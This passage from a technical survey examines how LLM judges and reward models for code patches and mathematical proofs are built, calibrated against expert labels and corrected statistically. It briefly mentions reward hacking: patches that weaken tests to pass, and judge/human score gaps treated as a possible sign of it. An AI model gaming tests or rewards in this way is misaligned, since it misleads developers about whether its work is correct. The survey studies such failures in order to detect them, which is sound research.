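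R4P compares patches with each other. If one patch crashes when a value is missing and another handles that case, comparing them makes the fault easier to notice. Xu and colleagues trained R4P from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) with GRPO, and the reward was the fraction of its four verdicts that were correct. Guessing all four correctly is unlikely, so unsound reasoning seldom earns the full reward.

Before training, the model judged 55.9% of patches correctly one at a time and 61.9% in groups of four. Training raised this to 72.2%, compared with 76.2% for GPT-5 (August 2025). R4P takes less than a second per patch, but the only repository code it receives is the lines in the patches. It tends to be less accurate on short patches, and Xu and colleagues advise against using it to reward very short ones.

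SWE-RM reads the full record of what the agent did, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. It outputs "YES" or "NO" without a critique, and its score is the probability of "YES". With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a judge could read only 12.5% of these records, while 128,000 tokens covered 99.5%.

When SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, the share of issues solved rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max (both 2025). A rival method that ran model-written tests reached 54.6% and 67.6%.

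Shum and colleagues also used SWE-RM together with tests to train an agent. If s is its score, from 0 to 1, the agent's reward is

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

Combining tests with SWE-RM's score never gives a failing patch a higher reward than a passing one, but it still separates better failing patches from worse ones. The agent solved 54.8% of issues after training with this combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. On a benchmark in several programming languages, the combined reward gave 35.7%, tests alone 33.3% and SWE-RM alone 33.0%. A poorly calibrated reward model, whose confidence did not match how often it was right, gave only 21.0%, although it was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt.

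In Agentic Rubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. The items cover which files should change, what the issue requires, how the program should behave, and whether the patch contains cheats such as weakened tests. GPT-5 marks each item as met or not, without running the patch. The score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. A patch that meets items with weights of 3, 2 and 1 but misses another with a weight of 3 scores 6/9, or 0.67.

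The next table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved when each method picked one of 16 patches.

| Method | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B | Patches by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.6% | 22.6% |
| Running tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Checklist | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| Perfect choice | 65.6% | 51.4% |

The checklist beat tests that a model had written, which are a weaker baseline than a project's own tests. Claude also wrote the checklists inside the benchmark's ready-made environments, so the experiment still required those environments to be built. When Claude wrote checklists from the issue alone, the results fell by 1.4 and 4.0 points, so most of the gain over a random choice did not depend on access to the repository.

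Raghavendra and colleagues then looked at patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classed 54% of the objections to these patches as useful, mostly because the patch missed the cause of the bug or an unusual case. It classed the rest as unhelpful, often because the checklist demanded one particular fix. Since GPT-5 had also marked the checklists, human reviewers might give a different split.

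Dockerless explores the repository before every verdict. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. A separate agent searches the files to answer each question, and the judge bases its verdict on the answers. Zeng and colleagues trained the judge from Qwen3.5-9B (2026) on explorations by the larger model GLM-5 (2026), keeping only explorations that led to a verdict matching the test result.

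The evaluation used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Dockerless scored 81.0 on SWE-bench Verified and 72.1 on a set with several programming languages, compared with 75.9 and 59.5 for GPT-5.4 (2026). With no questions, it scored 78.3 on SWE-bench Verified, so exploring the repository added less than three points.

Much of the rest may come from the reference patch, a known fix that Dockerless always receives along with the issue. Dockerless can still recognize a correct patch that doesn't match the reference. In one case it gave 0.996 to a correct patch written quite differently, while another trained judge gave the same patch 0.035. But because Dockerless needs a reference, it only works on issues that someone has already fixed, so it is better suited to training than to new work.

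Rewards from Dockerless worked nearly as well as rewards from real tests. They raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 62.0%, compared with 62.4% for tests. Dockerless took about three minutes per patch, longer than running the tests, so its advantage is avoiding the set-up work.

### High scores for programs that cannot run

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, found a case in which a judge's scores did not reveal a severe failure. He repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba, September 2024) and two checkpoints, or saved versions, trained further with GRPO, one on test results and the other on the verdicts of a larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Each model answered 421 short Python problems from two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, 32 times per problem in the original run and 128 times in the repeat.

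In the repeat, most answers from both trained checkpoints were not valid Python. The share that failed to parse, meaning that Python could not even read them as a program, rose from 0.42% to 63.04% for the test-trained checkpoint and to 66.90% for the judge-trained one. The untrained model stayed at about 0.4%. Nearly all the failures involved brackets, as in this line, which has one closing bracket too many:

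`for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`

Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers by reading them, with access to a reference solution. It approved 60.56% of the judge-trained checkpoint's answers that did not parse. The usual summary score, Pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem succeeds. By the judge's verdicts, the checkpoint's Pass@32 fell only from 96.67% in the original run to 93.95% in the repeat, even though two-thirds of the programs stopped working.

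The next table compares that checkpoint with the untrained model, using only answers from the repeat.

| Answers per problem | Judge, untrained model | Judge, trained checkpoint | Tests, untrained model | Tests, trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.12% | 68.10% | 33.74% | 11.42% |
| 32 | 96.10% | 93.95% | 42.88% | 24.73% |
| 128 | 97.15% | 96.44% | 44.18% | 28.27% |

With one answer per problem, the judge's scores show a gap of 16 points. With 128, the gap almost disappears, because a single approval counts as success however many other answers fail. A judge that approves 80% of the answers to a problem is almost certain to approve at least one of 32, and a judge that approves only 10% still has a chance of 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. When Fetanat counted only approved answers that also parsed, the checkpoint's Pass@128 fell from 96.44% to 66.51%. So on about 126 of the 421 problems,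 the judge approved only answers that could not run.

In a controlled experiment, Fetanat added an extra bracket to about 60% of the untrained model's answers, and the judge's Pass@32 fell from 96.20% to 95.96%. When every valid answer had an extra bracket, so that no program could run, Pass@32 was still 91.92%.

He recommends reporting every judge-based score together with the share of answers that parse. Python can check this instantly, without running the program or any tests. The check finds only syntax errors, so a program that parses can still be wrong.

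The study covers one incident of unknown cause. The records do not show whether the model files and settings were the same in both runs, so a fault in loading the checkpoints could explain the broken code. The results are therefore not evidence that GRPO caused the damage or that the checkpoints were reward hacking. The judge was an old model that had to answer with a single character and no reasoning. A current judge that reasons first might detect the brackets. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge, approved only 30.4% of the answers that did not parse.

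MBPP's tests were also flawed. They call a function by a specific name that the problem statements leave out, so a correct function with a different name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names and had the untrained model answer the problems again, its Pass@128 under the tests rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The damaged checkpoint's 28.27% is therefore probably too low as well, and part of the gap between the judge and the tests comes from correct programs that the tests rejected.

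## How is a judge checked against human labels?

A judge's accuracy is its agreement with a set of labels, so the figure can be no more reliable than the labels. Developers use four kinds of labels.

| Source of the labels | What agreement shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who read the work | The judge reaches a specialist's verdicts | Errors that the experts also missed |
| Reference answers | The judge can recognise a right final answer | Whether the reasoning is valid |
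| Test results | The judge can predict whether a program passes these tests | Faults the tests miss and correct programs they reject |
| Another model's verdicts | The judge resembles that model | Whether either of them is right |

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), people checked model-written solutions that had reached the right final answer. Compared with scores based on the final answer alone, requiring a valid proof as well lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) by 8% and that of o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) by almost 30%. If a judge accepted all those faulty proofs, comparing its verdicts with the reference answers would reveal none of its mistakes, because the final answers were correct.

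Labels from another model are the weakest of the four. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored only 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so agreement with these labels is mostly agreement between models. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, counts a proof as correct if GPT-5.5 (2026) accepts it in at least two of three votes. An author read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but if only 74% of accepted proofs were correct, a sample of ten would still be all correct about one time in 20. The author read only accepted proofs, so the check doesn't measure how many correct proofs GPT-5.5 rejected.

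### How experts label proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they collected expert labels. In four weeks, 13 graders marked 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems. All the graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. Graders and researchers wrote the marking rules together, including how many small omissions a correct proof may contain, and revised them after four experienced graders had marked about 300 proofs. The graders did not see which model had written a proof. They gave a reason for each verdict and could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain.

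Partway through grading, the researchers started showing graders a list of possible faults written by o4-mini (OpenAI, April 2025), without a verdict. Because the list could bias human labels towards o4-mini's judgements, the researchers compared how often graders agreed with the model before and after the change. They found no significant difference.

Two people marked about 10% of the proofs, and a coordinator reviewed their disagreements. The two verdicts matched 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

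0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. The true figure is probably higher, because most disagreements arose when one grader missed an error, and both graders will sometimes miss an error that is easy to overlook.

On labels like these, a judge as good as a second human grader would score about 90%, and a judge that made no mistakes would score about 95%. A score of 99% would suggest that the judge had learned the graders' mistakes.

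People agree less often when they award partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues say that, ideally, several graders would use a marking scheme and settle their differences before a grade becomes a label.

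### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge gave the same mix of verdicts at random. If 90% of proofs are valid, a judge that accepts every proof has pₒ and pₑ both equal to 0.9, so κ is 0.

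On a scale from 0 to 7, kappa treats a grade of 6 instead of 7 as no better than a grade of 0 instead of 7. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by its squared size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs that the expert graded i and the judge graded j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of grades were paired at random. The 49 is 7², the largest possible squared difference between two grades. Setting every weight to 1 when i and j differ, and to 0 when they match, gives ordinary kappa.

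Suppose an expert and two judges grade six proofs.

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Proof 5 | Proof 6 | Exact agreement | κ | κ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | | | |
| Judge A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Judge B | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Judge A mixes up two poor proofs, and its squared differences add up to 2, an average of 0.33 per proof. Judge B passes a bad proof and fails a good one, and its squared differences add up to 50, an average of 8.33. Pairing the grades at random would give an average of 13.83 for either judge, so κ_w is 1 − 0.33/13.83 = 0.98 for A and 1 − 8.33/13.83 = 0.40 for B.

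The experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study reached a weighted kappa (κ_w) of 0.76. The researchers cite 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in education and treat it as the minimum for judges of proofs.

A judge can have a high κ_w and still be consistently biased. If a judge graded every proof in the example one point higher than the expert did, except the one the expert gave a 7, it would match the expert on only one proof in six and still have a κ_w of 0.94.

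### Why a raw pass rate misleads

Developers often report the share of answers that a judge accepts as if it were the share that are right. Kong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) as a judge of hard proofs by various models, counting only whether its verdict was right. It accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. If a judge with these rates marked 1,000 proofs, of which 300 were valid, it would accept about 289 valid proofs and 435 invalid ones. The share accepted would be about 72%, although only 30% of the proofs were valid.

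| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 289 | 11 | 300 |
| Invalid proofs | 435 | 265 | 700 |
| Total | 724 | 276 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 72% of the proofs, although only 30% are valid, and only 40% of the proofs it passes are valid. The pass rate also understates progress, since it would rise by only 3.4 points if a better model raised the share of valid proofs from 30% to 40%.

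Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can undo the distortion. The judge accepts some valid proofs and some invalid ones, so

observed = true share × true acceptance rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − true rejection rate)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + true rejection rate − 1) / (true acceptance rate + true rejection rate − 1)

In the example, this is (0.724 + 0.379 − 1) / (0.964 + 0.379 − 1) = 0.103 / 0.343, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests.

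The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any measurement error. For example, if the developer had measured the true rejection rate as 42% instead of 37.9%, the corrected share would be 37% instead of 30%.

### Intervals that include calibration error

The two rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both experts and the judge have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in this sample as well as in the test set. Let θ be the corrected share, p the observed pass rate on n answers, a the true acceptance rate measured on m₁ right answers, and r the true rejection rate measured on m₀ wrong ones. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the standard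 error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² r(1 − r)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a + r − 1)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 1,000 judged proofs and a calibration set of 100 valid and 100 invalid ones, the example gives 30% plus or minus 21 points. Treating the two rates as exact would give plus or minus 8 points, which is far too confident.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with rates of 90% and 70%, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true shares, their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few true shares where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

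The experts could instead have marked 200 randomly chosen proofs from the test set without using the judge. That would have given a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points, much smaller than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than human marking alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If the two rates are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise when the true share is between 17% and 83%. They checked seven judges against these conditions using human votes on chat replies, and none qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) came close. On an easier chat benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did qualify.

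### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. Experts mark a random sample of the answers being evaluated, and the gap between their verdicts and the judge's on that sample corrects the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unmarked answers + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) on the marked answers

Suppose the judge accepts 72% of the proofs that experts haven't marked. On 100 proofs they have marked, the judge accepts 71 and the experts accept 30. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore 41 points higher than the experts', and subtracting this from 72% gives an estimate of 31%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, also weights the judge's verdicts, with a weight close to 0 when they contain little information and close to 1 when they are accurate. With enough labels, the estimate is then at least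 as precise as one based on the experts' marks alone.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built this method into evalstats, a free software package, and tested it in simulations. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. With N_lab expert labels among N judged answers, the estimate is as precise as one from

N_lab / [1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N)]

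expert labels alone. For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.12, so 200 labels among 1,000 proofs are worth about 222. Arawjo advises against using a judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2, and recommends at least 0.4, where the judge adds roughly half as many labels again. For right-or-wrong verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a kappa of about 0.43 and 0.6.

High agreement does not remove the need for a correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, where a sound test should find a false difference 5% of the time. Tests on raw right-or-wrong verdicts found one about 37% of the time in a case where kappa was 0.81. For graded scores, false differences were most likely when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a noisy judge's random errors hide its bias, while a more consistent judge makes the false difference look precise.

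An example with constructed data shows the opposite mistake, in which a judge misses a real improvement. A new prompt improves an assistant's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it, and the judge scores longer feedback higher. On 60 items, the judge's raw scores for the two versions differ by only −0.08 points, even though its agreement with human marks is high (0.83, where 1 is perfect). With 15 human marks for each version, the corrected difference is +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction doesn't require anyone to know that length was the problem.

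### The twice-the-data limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best method of correcting its verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit holds no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Verdicts and true labels are both right-or-wrong.
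- Experts mark a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the answers.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

The proof shows that no unbiased estimate can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), and that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the last condition.

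For example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 proofs right, and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the 1,000. Even if the judge rejects all 100 invalid proofs, it must also reject 100 valid ones to disagree with the experts on 10%, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels used with the judge are worth at most 180 without it.

A program that accepted every proof would also agree with the experts on 90% of these proofs, so the last condition describes a judge that is no more accurate than that program. The limit also covers a judge that is no more accurate than a program that rejects every proof, because the algebra is the same when right and wrong are swapped. The judge in the 30% example falls under this second case, since it agrees with the experts on only 55% of proofs and a program that rejected every proof would agree with them on 70%.

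The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than solving, as it often is when the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling on its benefit rises from the equivalent of twice as many human labels to four times as many. Dividing the answers into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely gained more than a factor of two for leading models.

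In tests on general knowledge questions and chat, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones, and was often well below two. Letting the judge state its confidence instead of giving a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 (both 2024).

### When the answering model changes

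Lee and colleagues show that a judge's two rates can be measured once and reused for a new model if that model differs only in how often it is right. This works because their formula does not depend on the share of valid proofs in the calibration set. The correction used in prediction-powered inference changes with that share. In the 30% example, the judge's pass rate was 42 points too high. If the next set were 60% valid and the judge's two rates stayed the same, its pass rate would be 83%, and subtracting the old 42 points would give 41% instead of 60%.

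However, a new model usually makes different mistakes too, and then the judge's error rates change. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of one weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. Suppose it accepts 95% of right solutions from both, and the stronger model is right 60% of the time. The judge will pass 90% of the stronger model's solutions. Correcting that figure with the rates measured on the weak model gives (0.90 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.68 − 1), or 92%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 90%.

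Errors that depend on the answering model can also reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for a judge that answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge gives A a score of 95, because A's 15 wrong answers match its own, and gives B 85, because B has only 5 wrong answers that match.

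*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured Youden's J separately for answers by Gemma 3 12B (2025) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024) to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
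| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but those in biology could not. In the harder subject, applying one model's calibration to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends measuring J for every answering model before sharing a calibration between them. This loses much of the intended saving, because each model then needs its own expert labels.

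### Choosing the calibration sample

The safest calibration set is a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Rates measured on difficult cases, where experts often prefer to spend their time, describe only those cases. Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial for a model to judge, so the rates of 96.4% and 37.9% in the example should not be used to correct pass rates on ordinary proofs. To compare two models on the same problems, Arawjo has the experts mark both models' answers to each sampled problem.

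Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each model and sets 15 as the minimum. Perfect agreement between the judge and the experts on a sample this small can mislead, because the correction then treats the judge as if it made no errors. He suggests adding two invented cases for each model, one false acceptance and one false rejection, and disclosing them.

The two-rate correction needs enough right and wrong answers to measure both rates. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each and use the results to decide how many more of each to label. Their shortcut for this assumes an accurate judge, so for a weak judge it is better to minimise the standard error directly. In the 30% example, this gives a split of about 172 invalid proofs and 28 valid ones, which narrows the interval from plus or minus 21 points to plus or minus 18. Nobody knows which proofs are valid before marking them,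 so the experts have to keep marking random proofs until they have enough of each.

A judge's error rates can also vary within a test set, for example between short and long proofs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the rates separately for different groups of answers, which requires labels from every group.

Developers must keep the calibration set apart from any data they use to improve the judge. Even rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements fits the judge to those cases, so the measured error rates will be lower than the judge's error rates on other cases.

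## How closely do judges agree with expert graders of proofs?

Six collections of expert-graded proofs, published between June 2025 and October 2026, show how closely judges match human graders. Three appeared earlier in this report: Dekoninck and colleagues' Open Proof Corpus, the 888 proofs that Kong and colleagues call VerifierBench (unrelated to CompassVerifier's test set of the same name), and the 48 solutions in Ospanov and colleagues' Trojan-Bench.

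Two more benchmarks cover competition problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics.

| Collection | Proofs | Graders | Grades | What the judge sees besides the problem and proof |
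|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus (June 2025) | 5,062, with 292 used to test judges | 13 people with olympiad experience | Correct or incorrect | Nothing, or a reference solution |
| ProofBench (October 2025) | 435, for 145 competition problems | 5 people with Putnam or olympiad experience | 0 to 7 | A reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither |
| IMO-GradingBench (November 2025) | 1,000, for 30 olympiad problems | Human experts | 0 to 7, grouped into four levels | Nothing |
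| QEDBench (February 2026) | Over 1,300, for 272 university problems | 48 people with doctoral-level training | Six grades from 0 to 1 | One of two rubrics |
| VerifierBench (July 2026) | 888, from undergraduate to doctoral level | Experts with doctoral-level training | Valid or invalid, with reasons | Nothing |
| Trojan-Bench (October 2026) | 48, for 6 olympiad problems | 2 experts | 0 to 7 | Nothing, or a reference solution and marking scheme |

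The newest judges discussed here, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came out before August 2026, and later models may score differently.

### Pass or fail on competition proofs

Judges came closest to human graders on the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) gave the right verdict on 89.3% of the 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% when it took the majority of five verdicts. Human graders agreed with each other on 90.4% of proofs in a different sample of the corpus. The differences between GPT-5's scores and this figure are too small to distinguish from chance, which could move GPT-5's score by about four points either way.

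Other judges scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) at 85.4% and o4-mini (OpenAI, April 2025) at 83.8%. GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025), which does not reason at length before answering, scored 61.4%. A program that rejected every proof would score 64%, because 36% of the test proofs were correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues also trained an 8B model on the human verdicts with GRPO, which raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs. On proofs from elsewhere, the model scored lower, but still better than before training.

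Four of the judges had also written proofs in the corpus, and three of them were least accurate when judging their own proofs. For example, o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) graded only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly.

Showing the judge a reference solution made little difference to its accuracy, perhaps because a proof may use a different approach from the reference. Accuracy changed by −0.3 points for GPT-5, −2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +2.8 for o3, all small enough to be due to chance.

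### Partial credit

Exact grades are much harder to match. For IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues group the grades into four levels (7, 4–6, 1–3 and 0) with roughly equal numbers of proofs in each, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best judge, o3, chose the right level 54.0% of the time.

The same paper reports far more impressive figures for ProofAutoGrader, a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its grades correlated with experts' grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. ProofAutoGrader has the advantage of a reference solution and grading guidelines. More importantly, these correlations compare 14 models' average grades over 30 problems each, and averaging can hide errors in individual grades. If a judge's grades are typically off by 2 points in random directions, its average over 30 proofs is off by only about 0.4.

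ProofAutoGrader can rank models fairly well and still misgrade many proofs. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, its grades on advanced problems had a correlation of 0.87 with human grades. Luong and colleagues found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional solutions, and they recommend that humans check individual grades. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) suggests treating a gap between this judge's grades and human grades as a possible sign of reward hacking.

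Ma and colleagues used ProofBench to measure how much each kind of help contributes to a judge's accuracy. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The table gives the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert's, in points out of 7.

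| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. It also narrowed the gap between strong and weak judges. With neither document, DeepSeek-R1's average error was 1.16 points larger than o3's, but with a marking scheme the difference was 0.23. With neither document, all the judges were too generous, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

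Part of this improvement comes from the judge sharing the experts' conventions for awarding points. The experts graded with the same schemes, so a scheme shows the judge how many points they would take off for a missing step, but it may not make the judge any better at detecting that the step is missing. These conventions are less useful to a judge that only has to pass or fail a proof.

With both documents, o3 came within one point of the expert on 76.5% of proofs. Two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, combines several gradings and has an average error of 0.93 points, slightly lower than o3's error with a single grading.

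### Flawed proofs that pass

On university mathematics, judges err mainly by being too lenient. In QEDBench, a proof passes if it scores at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025) passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) matched the experts across more subjects than any other judge, but it still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

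DeepSeek-V3 came nearest to the experts' overall pass rate, at 72.2%, but its errors partly cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the valid proofs and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones.

The judges' bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max (Alibaba, January 2025) scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) scored proofs about 0.15 too low, probably because they marked proofs down for omitting steps in standard integrations that experts take for granted. A judge checked on one branch of mathematics may therefore need checking again on another.

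Gonzalez and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 Pro a different rubric, which penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that more detailed instructions help little. This is consistent with the ProofBench results, because GPT-5.2 Pro had a rubric in both conditions, whereas Ma and colleagues compared a marking scheme with none. The experts also graded only with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the new one faithfully might have agreed with them less.

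VerifierBench shows over-acceptance most clearly. In the last column of the table below, a verdict gets credit only if the judge's reasons also match the expert's.

| Judge (all 2026 except gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) | True acceptance | True rejection | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
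| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude did, but it also rejected about one valid proof in five. Across all 11 judges, requiring judges to give the right reasons lowered balanced F1 by 9.0 points on average, from 66.8 to 57.8.

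Some of that fall may come from legitimate disagreement about what is wrong with a proof. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level problems, human graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty.

VerifierBench also overstates how often judges fail in ordinary use, because it leaves out proofs that are trivial to judge.

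### Valid proofs that fail

Judges can also be too harsh. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), o3-mini (OpenAI, January 2025) graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university course, given the rubric and the instructor's solution. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on 86.7% of the grades for solution quality, while the judge agreed with the graduate assistants on 67.3% and with the undergraduate assistants on 62.7%. On the last part, it agreed with each group on only 33.3% of the grades.

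The judge often found real mistakes but penalised them too heavily. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for not following the instructor's approach. A reference solution can therefore make a judge less fair if the judge treats it as the only acceptable proof. This result comes from one question in one course, but it shows that judges are not always lenient.

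One possible remedy is to check each objection before rejecting a proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a judge that rejects a solution only if an independent check confirms an error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a similar confirmation step on 21 research-level proofs. With this step, the judge found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The ordinary judges in the comparison missed the flaws and rejected valid proofs over gaps that did not exist.

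### Errors inserted on purpose

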